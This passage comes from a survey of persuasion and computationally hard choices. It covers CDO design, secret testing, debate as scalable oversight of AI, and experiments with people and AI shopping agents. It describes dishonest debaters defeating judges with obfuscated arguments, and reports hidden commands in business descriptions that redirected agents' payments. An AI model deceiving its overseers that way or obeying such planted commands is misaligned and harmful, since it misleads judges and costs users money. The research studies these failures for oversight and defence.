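On one reading, she chooses badly. *Technical Perspective* describes such buyers as fully informed, with correct beliefs about defaults. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, similarly distinguish information a buyer lacks from information she could obtain but that would take too much computation to work out. To be safe, this buyer needs to know the lowest expected payout over all the ways of picking 2n lemon classes. More data about loans wouldn't help her find it, because she would have to search through combinations, as the shopper searches through baskets,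 but within a single option.

On the other reading, the buyer has the wrong beliefs. How a dishonest seller packs the loans depends on which classes are lemons, so if he has planted a trap, the diagram effectively lists the lemons. A buyer who applied Bayes' rule correctly would recover that list and expect the rigged products to fail, but the bounded buyer still expects them to pay. She would choose correctly if somebody told her the true expected payouts, whereas the greedy shopper already knows the expected values and still picks the wrong basket.

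The second reading fits the standard model better, because in that model a posterior belief results from correct updating, which this buyer hasn't managed. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to give the buyer one trustworthy number, the portfolio's expected payout. The shopper instead needs somebody to name a better basket.

A buyer who knows her limits can avoid both mistakes by assuming that every portfolio contains a trap and paying less for it. Honest sellers then lose money, because they have no simple way to prove that their diagrams contain no dense cluster. Arora and colleagues work through an example in which 10% of the classes are lemons and the seller, who needs cash, values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents. The table shows how much he loses because buyers can't see which loans are bad, as a percentage of what the loans would be worth without lemons.

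| How he sells | Seller's loss |
|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | 6.2% |
| Many CDOs, to unlimited buyers | 2.3% |
| Many CDOs, to bounded buyers who assume a trap | 8.5% |
| Nothing sold | 9% |

Experience might not help buyers much either. In the simple model, lemon classes are easy to spot afterwards because every loan in them defaults. But if default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes, many good classes look just like lemons even after all the losses are known. Arora and colleagues show that, under a related hardness assumption, buyers may still be unable to find the trap. They add that this would make their theory hard to test against market data.

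### A packing that leaves little to rig

If buyers can't check an arbitrary diagram, the seller could be required to fill in a published one that provably contains no dense cluster, as Zuckerman (2019) proposes in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*. The seller can put the lemons anywhere in it, and buyers only have to confirm that the seller used the right diagram.

The diagram is an expander graph, in which any small group of assets reaches nearly as many different products as it could. Suppose that each asset appears in 40 products, so 100 lemons take up 4,000 places, and that any 100 assets are guaranteed to reach at least 3,800 different products. At most 200 of the places can be repeats, so at least 3,600 products contain exactly one lemon. This is true wherever the seller puts the lemons, so he has little to gain by rearranging them. Zuckerman's theorem shows that moving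 the lemons changes the total value of any tranche by at most a tenth of the total value the lemons take out of the products.

This remedy doesn't depend on any unproved hardness assumption, but it does restrict the market:

- Assets may affect one another only through common factors, such as the state of the economy.
- Whatever those factors turn out to be, a good asset must be at least as likely as a lemon to reach any given payout. (Zuckerman proves a weaker bound without this condition.)
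- Every asset must appear in the same number of products, and the lemons must take up fewer places than there are products.

The question remains open for CDOs built from other CDOs. The lemons still lower the products' value, because the design removes only the extra gain from placing them cleverly.

Size is a problem here too, because with 10,000 products and 40 appearances per asset, the paper's explicit construction gives no useful guarantee for even one lemon. Most random diagrams are much better expanders, but it appears hard to certify that a particular one is good, which is the buyer's original difficulty. A trusted authority could instead draw the diagram at random. The seller would have to fix the order of his assets before the draw, because otherwise he could try different orders until one suited him.

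### Hiding the test

In many markets, buyers rely on a quality test that sellers know in detail. Volkswagen designed diesel engines that ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Buchsbaum and colleagues also cite reports that Fiat's emissions controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, slightly longer than the 20-minute German test. They prove that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs, some product answers every test case correctly and every other input incorrectly.

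They therefore look for ways to keep the test from the seller. A new test for each product would work but is expensive. Exam boards spread the cost by giving many candidates the same new test on the same day. Buchsbaum and colleagues instead propose secure computation, mainly for buyers of AI models. Several computers jointly work out a score without revealing the test to the seller or the model to the buyer, so the buyer can use the test again. Scores would gradually reveal the test, so the system adds random noise to each one and reports only "pass" or "fail". With n test cases, it can judge roughly n² models, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if sellers use earlier verdicts to design their next model.

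The guarantee requires a very large test. By the theorem's formulas, the buyer needs about six million cases to have a 90% chance of correctly judging every model whose true score is more than 10 percentage points from the pass mark. The computation is manageable. In an experiment that used data from the lending company Lending Club and left out the noise, three servers took 15.4 seconds to apply a lender's hidden model of 32 decision trees to a customer's hidden financial records. The computation is secure only if at most one of the three servers is corrupt. In a real sale, the seller would also have to deliver the same model he submitted for testing.

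Keeping a test secret helps only if a random sample of conditions would reveal the defect. An engine that pollutes on most roads will fail a secret test on randomly chosen roads. The CDO buyer gains nothing from hiding her test, because under the dense-subgraph assumption no fast test can distinguish rigged portfolios from unrigged ones.

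## What a rival adviser or a proof can repair

The greedy shopper buys A because she never considers B and C together, but she can value any basket that somebody names. If the seller of B and C suggests buying both, she compares their value of 100 with the 60 she expects from A and buys B and C. The seller doesn't need to know how good A is, and his suggestion works whatever message she has received.

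### Comparing instead of searching

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate the same point with the choice of a holiday destination. One adviser suggests Alaska. The traveller can't tell whether a better destination exists, but if a second adviser suggests Bali, she can compare the two. If she ranks every pair correctly and each adviser wants his own suggestion to win, the first adviser can be sure of winning only if he
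 names the best destination at the start.

Naming an option is also safer for her than giving her information. Accurate news about A's quality can lower the greedy shopper's average from 100 to 94. But if she keeps her own basket unless a named one is worth more, naming another basket can never lower the expected value of what she buys. A bad suggestion wastes only the time she spends adding it up.

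The rival adviser has to find a better basket. Finding the best one may be NP-hard for him too, but any improvement helps the receiver, and he may have more computing power than she does.

The rival adviser also has to want to name the better choice. The earlier shopper with a budget of 12 buys the sender's item and one of three others, and gets 90 instead of 120. The owner of the one of those three she already buys gains nothing by telling her to buy all three, but the owners of the other two would each gain a sale.

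The sender may also pay the rival to keep quiet. Suppose the sender, who sells A, makes a profit of m on each sale, and the rival makes r whenever the shopper buys B and C. The rival's silence lets the 3/7 scheme work, which earns the sender 0.6m and costs the rival 0.6r. If m is greater than r, some payment leaves both better off and the shopper worse off.

A rival's silence doesn't by itself prove that no better basket exists. Suppose the receiver thinks there is an even chance that one exists, and that an honest rival would find it 80% of the time. If he says nothing, the chance falls to one in six. If she also thinks there is an even chance that the sender has bought his silence, it falls only to three in eight. If she has no idea how well he searches, she can't work out how much his silence should lower the chance.

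In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) reach a similar conclusion about parties who supply verifiable information. Competition between them doesn't generally protect an unsophisticated decision maker, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

### Rivals who only reveal facts

Most theory about competing senders concerns what they reveal rather than which options they name. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study senders who all know the state, announce their schemes at the same time and send separate messages to an exact receiver. If she has a single best option in every state, there is an equilibrium in which she always learns what it is, because no sender can change her mind alone when all the others tell her the truth. By the paper's formula, five senders with only 75 possible messages each are enough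 for a choice among 30 million portfolios.

They also cite an earlier result that full revelation is the only equilibrium when the senders' interests are exactly opposed and enough messages are possible. This applies to the greedy shopper too, because she responds to news about A just as the judge responds to news about guilt. Competition between A's seller and a rival who wants to stop him would cut A's sales from 60% to 30% and raise her average from 76 to 94. Her average would reach 100 only if somebody named B and C.

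When senders' interests partly agree, they may settle on less than full revelation. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to look for arrangements in which no sender could gain by slightly changing his own scheme. The arrangements they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full revelation did.

The outcome of such competition is hard to predict. Even with two senders, computing one sender's best scheme against the other's is NP-hard, and so is getting very close to it. Each message from the other sender gives the receiver a different belief, so a sender has to design one scheme that works for all of these beliefs. Dughmi and Xu had shown that a similar problem, persuading a whole group with one public message, is hard. If the receiver is sometimes indifferent between options, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding one in an ordinary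 two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This hardness result holds even with only two senders, two states and four options, if the senders have many possible messages.

The receiver can sometimes do better by choosing how to consult rival advisers. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends hearing advisers with opposed interests one after another and in public, which has an equilibrium that withstands collusion and gives everybody what they would get with full information. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), a receiver facing imperfectly informed senders can adopt a randomised decision rule that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. But even full information is worth only 94 to the greedy shopper, so better reports don't fully solve her problem.

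### A proof from the sender

A receiver with no trustworthy rival adviser could ask for a proof that no basket is better than the one recommended. Some of these proofs are very short. Suppose she has heard a "good" report, so A is worth 60 to her, and somebody recommends B and C. No item is worth more than 10 per unit of cost, and she has 10 to spend, so no basket can be worth more than 100. B and C together are worth exactly 100, so no other basket can be better.

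This is an example of linear-programming duality. If items can be split, choosing a basket is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual sets a price y on each unit of budget and a surcharge u on each item. It looks for the lowest value of

10y + u_A + u_B + u_C,

subject to 6y + u_A ≥ 60, 5y + u_B ≥ 50 and 5y + u_C ≥ 50, with no negative prices.

The three conditions ensure that no item is worth more than its share of the budget, at price y, plus its surcharge. Any prices that satisfy them therefore give an upper limit on the value of any basket. The proof above uses y = 10 and no surcharges. By the strong duality theorem, the lowest such limit equals the value of the best basket when items can be split. A sender who has found that basket can always prove that it is the best, and the receiver needs to check only one inequality per item.

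When items can't be split, the limit still holds but may be higher than any basket can reach. Suppose she learns that A is worth 80. The lowest limit is now 120 (y = 10 and a surcharge of 20 on A), which is the value of A plus four-fifths of B. B and C are still her best basket, but this proof shows only that no basket beats them by more than 20. She can finish the proof by considering two cases: if she buys A, nothing else fits and she gets 80, and if she doesn't, she gets at most 100. With many items, such a proof may require splitting the cases repeatedly, and their number can double each time.

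A cleverer kind of proof probably can't avoid this in general. If every optimal basket had a short proof of optimality that a receiver could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A rival can refute a false claim of optimality just by showing the receiver a better basket, even though an honest sender sometimes can't give a short proof of a true claim.

She could also accept a weaker proof, for example that a basket is worth at least 80% of the upper limit. B and C together pass this test whether A is worth 60 (100 out of 100) or 80 (100 out of 120). A alone fails in both cases, with 60% and 67%. She could use the test to see that her own greedy choice might be poor, but not to find out what to buy instead. Sometimes no basket passes. If the only two items each cost 5.01 and are each worth 50.10, she can afford just one of them, but the limit is 100.

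### When two options are hard to compare

Some options take too much work to evaluate even after someone has named them. A person who must approve a long contract or a large change to a program may be unable to check it all, let alone compare it with an alternative. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to judge AI outputs of this kind. Two AI models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which wins. The aim is to narrow the disagreement to one step that the judge can check.

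One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 170. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 170. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half that she has miscounted, and she splits that half the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that number is prime.

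If two rival advisers both play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes deciding whether a basket is the best one. A single adviser who must give an answer the judge can check is limited to problems in NP.

The judge may not need to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step he says is wrong. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step and three more to check it.

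These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob can pick the right half of the range only if he can count the primes in it himself. The underlying assumption, as Irving and colleagues state it, is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

### Flaws that nobody can find

After testing debate with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this assumption in 2020. *Debate update* describes "obfuscated arguments", which both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can find the error.

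Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, his opponent can split the claim again. If he says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, his opponent can say the same about the honest side's proof.

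Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could argue that a mistake in his own proof would be easy to find. But in debates about physics problems, they found dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that would support the answer and each have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

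A judge can still check steps at random, which works well if a wrong conclusion requires many false steps. If at least 100 of 1,000 steps must be false, 30 random checks will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If one false step is enough, 30 checks will find it only 3% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify with that power. A rival who can't find the flaw in an argument therefore helps the judge little more than one who stays silent. The limit on computing power shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class for which a single adviser could write down a proof that a fast randomised algorithm can check.

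### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to require the full argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a mistake, and a person judges only that step. Bob doesn't need to search for hidden factors, because he can check each step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

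Human judgements vary, so they also give a version in which Alice states probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins the point if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version requires that small errors in the probabilities can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If K is the most that the conclusion's probability can change per unit of error in the judgements, the number of human judgements grows as K². As written, the protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K = 1, although the proof isn't optimised to keep this number low.

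A bigger limitation is that Alice must be able to write an argument in which a person could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to produce, even when an AI model's own reasoning is short. Splitting the argument up as the debate proceeds would avoid most of the writing but bring back the obfuscation problem.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

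*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice split her argument into claims but changes Bob's task. He gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and she earns points if she is right about the direction of his error.

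Suppose she makes ten claims to Bob. One is false, but neither of them knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a correct argument if it depends on every one of its claims. The protocol therefore works only for questions with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The theorem has two parts:

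- If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every claim and has a ρ-stable argument, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any opponent, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average earnings to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly.

The second part holds even if her arguments are unstable, so she can't gain from obfuscation. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten claims, so each split has to be small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

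*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with spot checks. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the conclusion, so checking one at random has at least a 26% chance of catching her. If she lists only 50, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. Bob may reject such an argument as too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

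For other kinds of argument, Bob decides what to check by solving a linear program like the shopper's dual. He gives each claim a weight, keeping the total as low as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The lowest possible total for all the claims is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. Bob then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If there are enough errors to overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim.

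If the argument about each paper splits the same way, for three levels in all, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements. With ρ = 4, one run of the debate uses one judgement and has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. Two hundred runs would catch it about 96% of the time. Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this one holds for each question rather than on average, and honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and has no access to how people reach them.

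The receiver may not need a rival when an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and they construct proofs for robust arguments that need only one adviser. The receiver has to check roughly 1/ε judgements, or on the order of a hundred if ε is 1%. The paper also cites a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, she has to check them all. A rival still helps with such fragile arguments when the sender has written them out in full, because the rival can read through them and point to the false step.

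All these theorems describe good play, which training may not produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI models should focus on what they can learn. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) gives a learning method for games with very many actions, in which a player's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. For 30 million portfolios, that logarithm is about 17. But the method relies on an oracle, a routine that searches for the player, and in a knapsack problem the search is the hard part. The judge may also be a weak point if it is a weaker AI model, as experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggest.

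Spot checks can help a receiver compare two large options. Suppose the sender says that his plan's thousand parts are worth 100 in total, and she knows that a rival plan is worth 90. If the rival plan is really better, parts that the sender claims are worth more than 10 in total must be worth nothing. If she picks parts to check with probability proportional to their claimed value, each check has more than a 10% chance of finding a worthless part, and 30 checks will find at least one about 96% of the time. If the rival plan is worth 99, she may need 300 checks to be as confident, but a shortfall small enough to escape 30 checks would probably do her little harm.

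Spot checks are much less useful for a claim that no other basket is better. With 30 items, the obvious way to split this claim gives about a billion parts, one for each alternative basket, and one false part makes the whole claim false. Random checks would almost certainly miss a single false part, so she needs a rival who has already found the better basket.

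## Laboratory experiments: people and AI agents facing hard choices

A sender who plans against the greedy rule assumes that the receiver follows it. But people can try several baskets, swap items and go back, and AI shopping agents choose in ways that nobody designed. Experiments show roughly how people and AI agents choose, and how far interested parties exploit the way they do.

### Filling a knapsack by hand

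Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 volunteers eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items each. The screen showed each item's value and weight. Participants clicked to add or remove items while the computer tracked the totals. They had two attempts at each problem, with up to four minutes per attempt. Each attempt paid up to $4, with more money for more valuable sets.

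People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts. On average, the sets they submitted were worth 97.4% of the best one, which is less impressive given that filling the knapsack at random would average 85.3%. But they tried about 14 different sets per attempt, and random search would have found the best one only about 10% of the time, so they clearly weren't choosing at random.

People usually picked the wrong set but lost little by it, though even small errors can be useful to a sender. They got closest to the best value on the problems they solved least often. Murawski and Bossaerts think this is because people put more effort into harder problems, but those problems may also have had more sets nearly as good as the best.

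People's choices resembled the greedy rule mainly in their first few moves, when they tended to take the items with the most value per unit of weight. Then they kept searching and did better than the greedy rule would have. But most of the items they removed were ones they had just added. They rarely removed an early choice, even when it didn't belong in the best set, and their first full knapsack strongly predicted how far their final answer was from the best one. The follower in the pricing model had a similar weakness, since she never removed the small objects once they were in. So if a sender gets his item in early, it might stay in even if the receiver keeps searching.

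People also seemed not to know when they had found the best set. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second. They may have forgotten it, but anyone who knew it was the best would have had a good reason to remember it. This fits the theory, in which confirming that a set is the best can be as hard as finding it.

The 20 participants tried very different sets. On average, each tried 3.6% of the possible sets for a problem, but together they tried 42.1%, and for every problem at least one of them found the best set quickly. A receiver who can't find a better set may therefore know somebody who can.

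### Which problems people get wrong

The number of items is only a rough guide to difficulty. Murawski and Bossaerts also use Sahni-k, the number of items a solver has to choose by trial and error before the greedy rule correctly fills in the rest. If k is 0, the greedy rule alone gives the best set. If k is 2, the solver has to try every pair of items as a starting point and fill the remaining space greedily each time. People solved fewer problems as k rose.

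By this measure, a message can make a receiver's problem harder. Before the shopper in the A, B, C example hears anything, the greedy rule leads her to B and C, so k is 0. After a "good" report it leads her to A, and she finds B and C only if she tries starting with one of them, so k is 1. For the shopper with a budget of 12 and three items worth 40 each, k is 2. Most people could probably solve either problem because there are so few items. With a longer list, a sender could try to push k higher.

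An earlier experiment with 124 people found the same pattern, and so did *Not so smart?* (2023), in which participants solved 50.3% of the problems. *Not so smart?* was mainly a test of "smart" drugs, which made people put in more effort but lowered the quality of that effort. All three experiments used the same eight problems, so the evidence for Sahni-k is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Murawski and Bossaerts acknowledge that eight problems are too few to separate the effect of k from that of awkward arithmetic. For instance, when heavy items are also valuable, the ratios are close together and hard to rank in one's head.

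A different task gives broader support. Franco and colleagues showed people six items, a budget and a target, and asked whether any set of items within the budget was worth at least the target. Each person answered 72 questions, with 25 seconds for each. The hard questions mostly have targets in the middle range, because it is easy to reach a very low target or rule out a very high one. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022) uses these data to show that measures of a question's computational difficulty predict how well people do. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which 20 people answered 78% of questions correctly, when guessing would have given about half.

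*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (2018) points out that nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes, so whether a theory about computers applies to people is an empirical question. In all of these experiments, though, participants knew exactly what each item was worth, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

### True reports that are hard to read

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether senders make information hard to understand on purpose. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10. He had to report it truthfully, but could do so as a single number or as a list of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The computer picked the numbers in the list, which ranged from −10 to 10. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. She earned more the closer her guess was, and the sender earned more the higher it was.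 The main sessions had 294 participants, who played 30 rounds each, switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round.

In theory, senders shouldn't be able to hide low numbers in long lists. Suppose only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 use them. A receiver who can't read the list would guess somewhere between 1 and 3, so a sender with a 3 would do better to report it simply. Then only senders with a 1 or 2 would use long lists, and those with a 2 would have the same reason to switch. Receivers should therefore take any long list to mean 1.

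Senders used long lists anyway. When the number was 1 or 2, over 72% of them chose a list of at least 15 numbers. When it was 9 or 10, over 72% chose a list of five or fewer. In between they were divided, and the average list had almost ten numbers. This paid off, because receivers guessed too high:

| Reports of 15 or more numbers | Average |
|---|---|
| The secret number | 3.7 |
| The receiver's guess | 4.2 |
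| The guess implied by receivers' beliefs about senders | 2.5 |

The last row comes from questions at the end of the session about when senders had used long lists. Receivers knew that a long list was bad news. If they had judged by length alone, they would have guessed too low. Jin and colleagues conclude that receivers trusted their own addition too much. A receiver who knows her total may be wrong should lower her guess towards what long lists usually mean, but an overconfident one doesn't lower it enough.

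The direct evidence of overconfidence is modest. In a test of four sums with 20 numbers each, 34% of 160 participants got all four right and 42% thought they had. They correctly predicted other people's average score of 2.7. Receivers answered the questions about senders after 30 rounds of feedback and were not paid for accuracy, so they may have understood less while they were playing. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* (2022) concludes more cautiously that receivers may be overconfident, or may be naive about why senders use long lists.

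Feedback reduced receivers' losses on medium and long lists from about 18% of their best available payoff to about 13%, but senders with low numbers were still using long lists in the last ten rounds. By contrast, in earlier experiments where senders could stay silent instead of sending a list, repeated feedback eventually led nearly all of them to disclose. Senders didn't fully exploit complexity. Those with a 1 earned about half of what they could have expected, mainly because some of them reported it simply.

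A computer can easily add 20 numbers, but a person with a minute to do it finds the task tedious. The receiver's difficulty here is finding out the state of the world, and once she knows it, she has nothing left to work out.

### Products with unnecessary attributes

Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, studied sellers who could complicate a product and set its price. Kalayci (2011), in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, describes the experiment in full. Two sellers offered products of different quality to two buyers. Each seller could split his product's quality into as many as five attributes. Splitting was free and left the total quality unchanged. Buyers had 15 seconds to multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results and subtract the price.

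In one example, product A has attributes of 4, 4, 11 and 36 with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and costs 50. Product B has a single attribute of 73 and costs 45. A is the better buy, with a net value of 36 against B's 28, but working out A's value takes a lot more arithmetic.

Sellers used more than one attribute about 65% of the time. Buyers made the wrong choice about 30% of the time, and were about 35 percentage points more likely to do so if at least one product had several attributes. Further attributes made little difference. The wrong choices cost buyers only about 6% of what they could have earned from the offers they received.

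This figure leaves out the effect on the offers themselves. Kalayci and Potters ran the same market with computerised buyers who always chose correctly, and sellers earned 12 points less per round than with human buyers, on products worth between 60 and 100. Prices rose with the number of attributes only when the buyers were human, so sellers weren't just using attributes to coordinate on higher prices. When some buyers can't tell which offer is better, a seller who charges more loses fewer customers, and the buyers who choose correctly pay the higher price too. The experiment had only 48 participants, in eight independent groups.

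*Price complexity in laboratory markets* (2024), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports a larger effect. When sellers could split a price into 16 parts instead of stating a single number, the rate of buyers' mistakes rose by more than 16 percentage points, from about 1%, and average transaction prices rose by more than 70%.

Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem. Kalayci found that adding a third seller lowered prices and left buyers better off, but each seller made his product just as complicated as before. In the CFPB's markets, sellers could compete for sales by making their prices more complex instead of lowering them. In Fehr and Wu's *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (2021), sellers could complicate their products with add-ons, and buyers decided how long to search. Competition lowered the headline prices, but total prices stayed well above cost,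 and buyers made mistakes and wasted time searching.

### AI agents with too many results

Software that shops for people could make much of this harmless, since it can add up attributes and fees instantly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such software does in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with AI agents acting for the businesses, and paid for an order. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer, and among complete orders, a cheaper one was better.

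When the researchers handed each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Giving them more search results made things worse still. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers raised the number of results from 3 to 100 and measured how much customers gained in total:

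| Customer's agent | Fall in customers' total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

A longer list can't make an exact receiver worse off, because she can ignore the additions. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with long lists start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

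In tests of whether the order of offers mattered, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, it was 4.5-fold (60% for the first offer and 13.3% for the third). These rates don't measure how much the habit harms customers, since a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But they do show that a business could gain more from a fast reply than from a better offer. The order of the search results mattered much less. The leading models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared on the list, while a small open model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

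Some businesses in the simulation also lied, for example by inventing awards or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. These tricks fall outside the theory of persuasion, which rules out lying. A model that resists them may still be vulnerable to true information arranged to exploit its habits.

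### Position, badges and wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured such habits with a mock online shop whose pages showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, then estimated how each feature affected the choices of three AI models.

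The table shows how often, based on their estimates, each model would choose a product if all eight were identical. If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5%. The last column gives the price increase that would cancel the benefit of moving a product from the bottom row to the top.

| Model | Best position | Worst position | Value of the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) | About 113% of the price |
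| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) | About 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) | About 17% |

Choosing the top product from a set of identical ones is harmless, but the last column shows a more worrying effect. Two of the models would pay about twice as much for a product because it was in the top row. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much, and similar effects appeared when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

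A badge reading "Overall Pick" raised the chance of choosing a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The models also made mistakes when the right choice was obvious. When products differed only in rating and one was rated 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Explaining these errors doesn't require a theory of computational hardness, because finding the highest of eight ratings is easy.

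The last experiment in the paper comes closer to persuasion. The researchers gave an AI model acting for one seller the product page and every product's share of past sales, and asked it to rewrite the seller's description without inventing any features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new text. On average, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful one raised the product's share by 23.6 points. The seller's agent had only one try, and it used the buyer's past purchases without needing to know how the buyer worked.

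These numbers come from tests of 2025 models and may not hold for later ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller who had learned the earlier bias would have had to test the model again.

### Putting the sender and the hard choice together

None of these experiments has both an informed sender and an NP-hard choice. Experiments built directly on the standard model of persuasion don't combine the two either. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models play a court that hears evidence from old London trials. They varied the order of the evidence and the rule for updating beliefs, but the court only had to convict or acquit.

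| Experiment | Who influences what the receiver sees | What the receiver has to do | NP-hard in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murawski and Bossaerts | Only the researchers | Find the best set of items | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | An informed sender | Add up to 20 numbers | No |
| Kalayci and Potters | Two competing sellers | Compare two products | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Competing businesses | Choose one business | No |
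| Allouah and colleagues | The researchers, or one seller's agent | Choose one of eight products | No |
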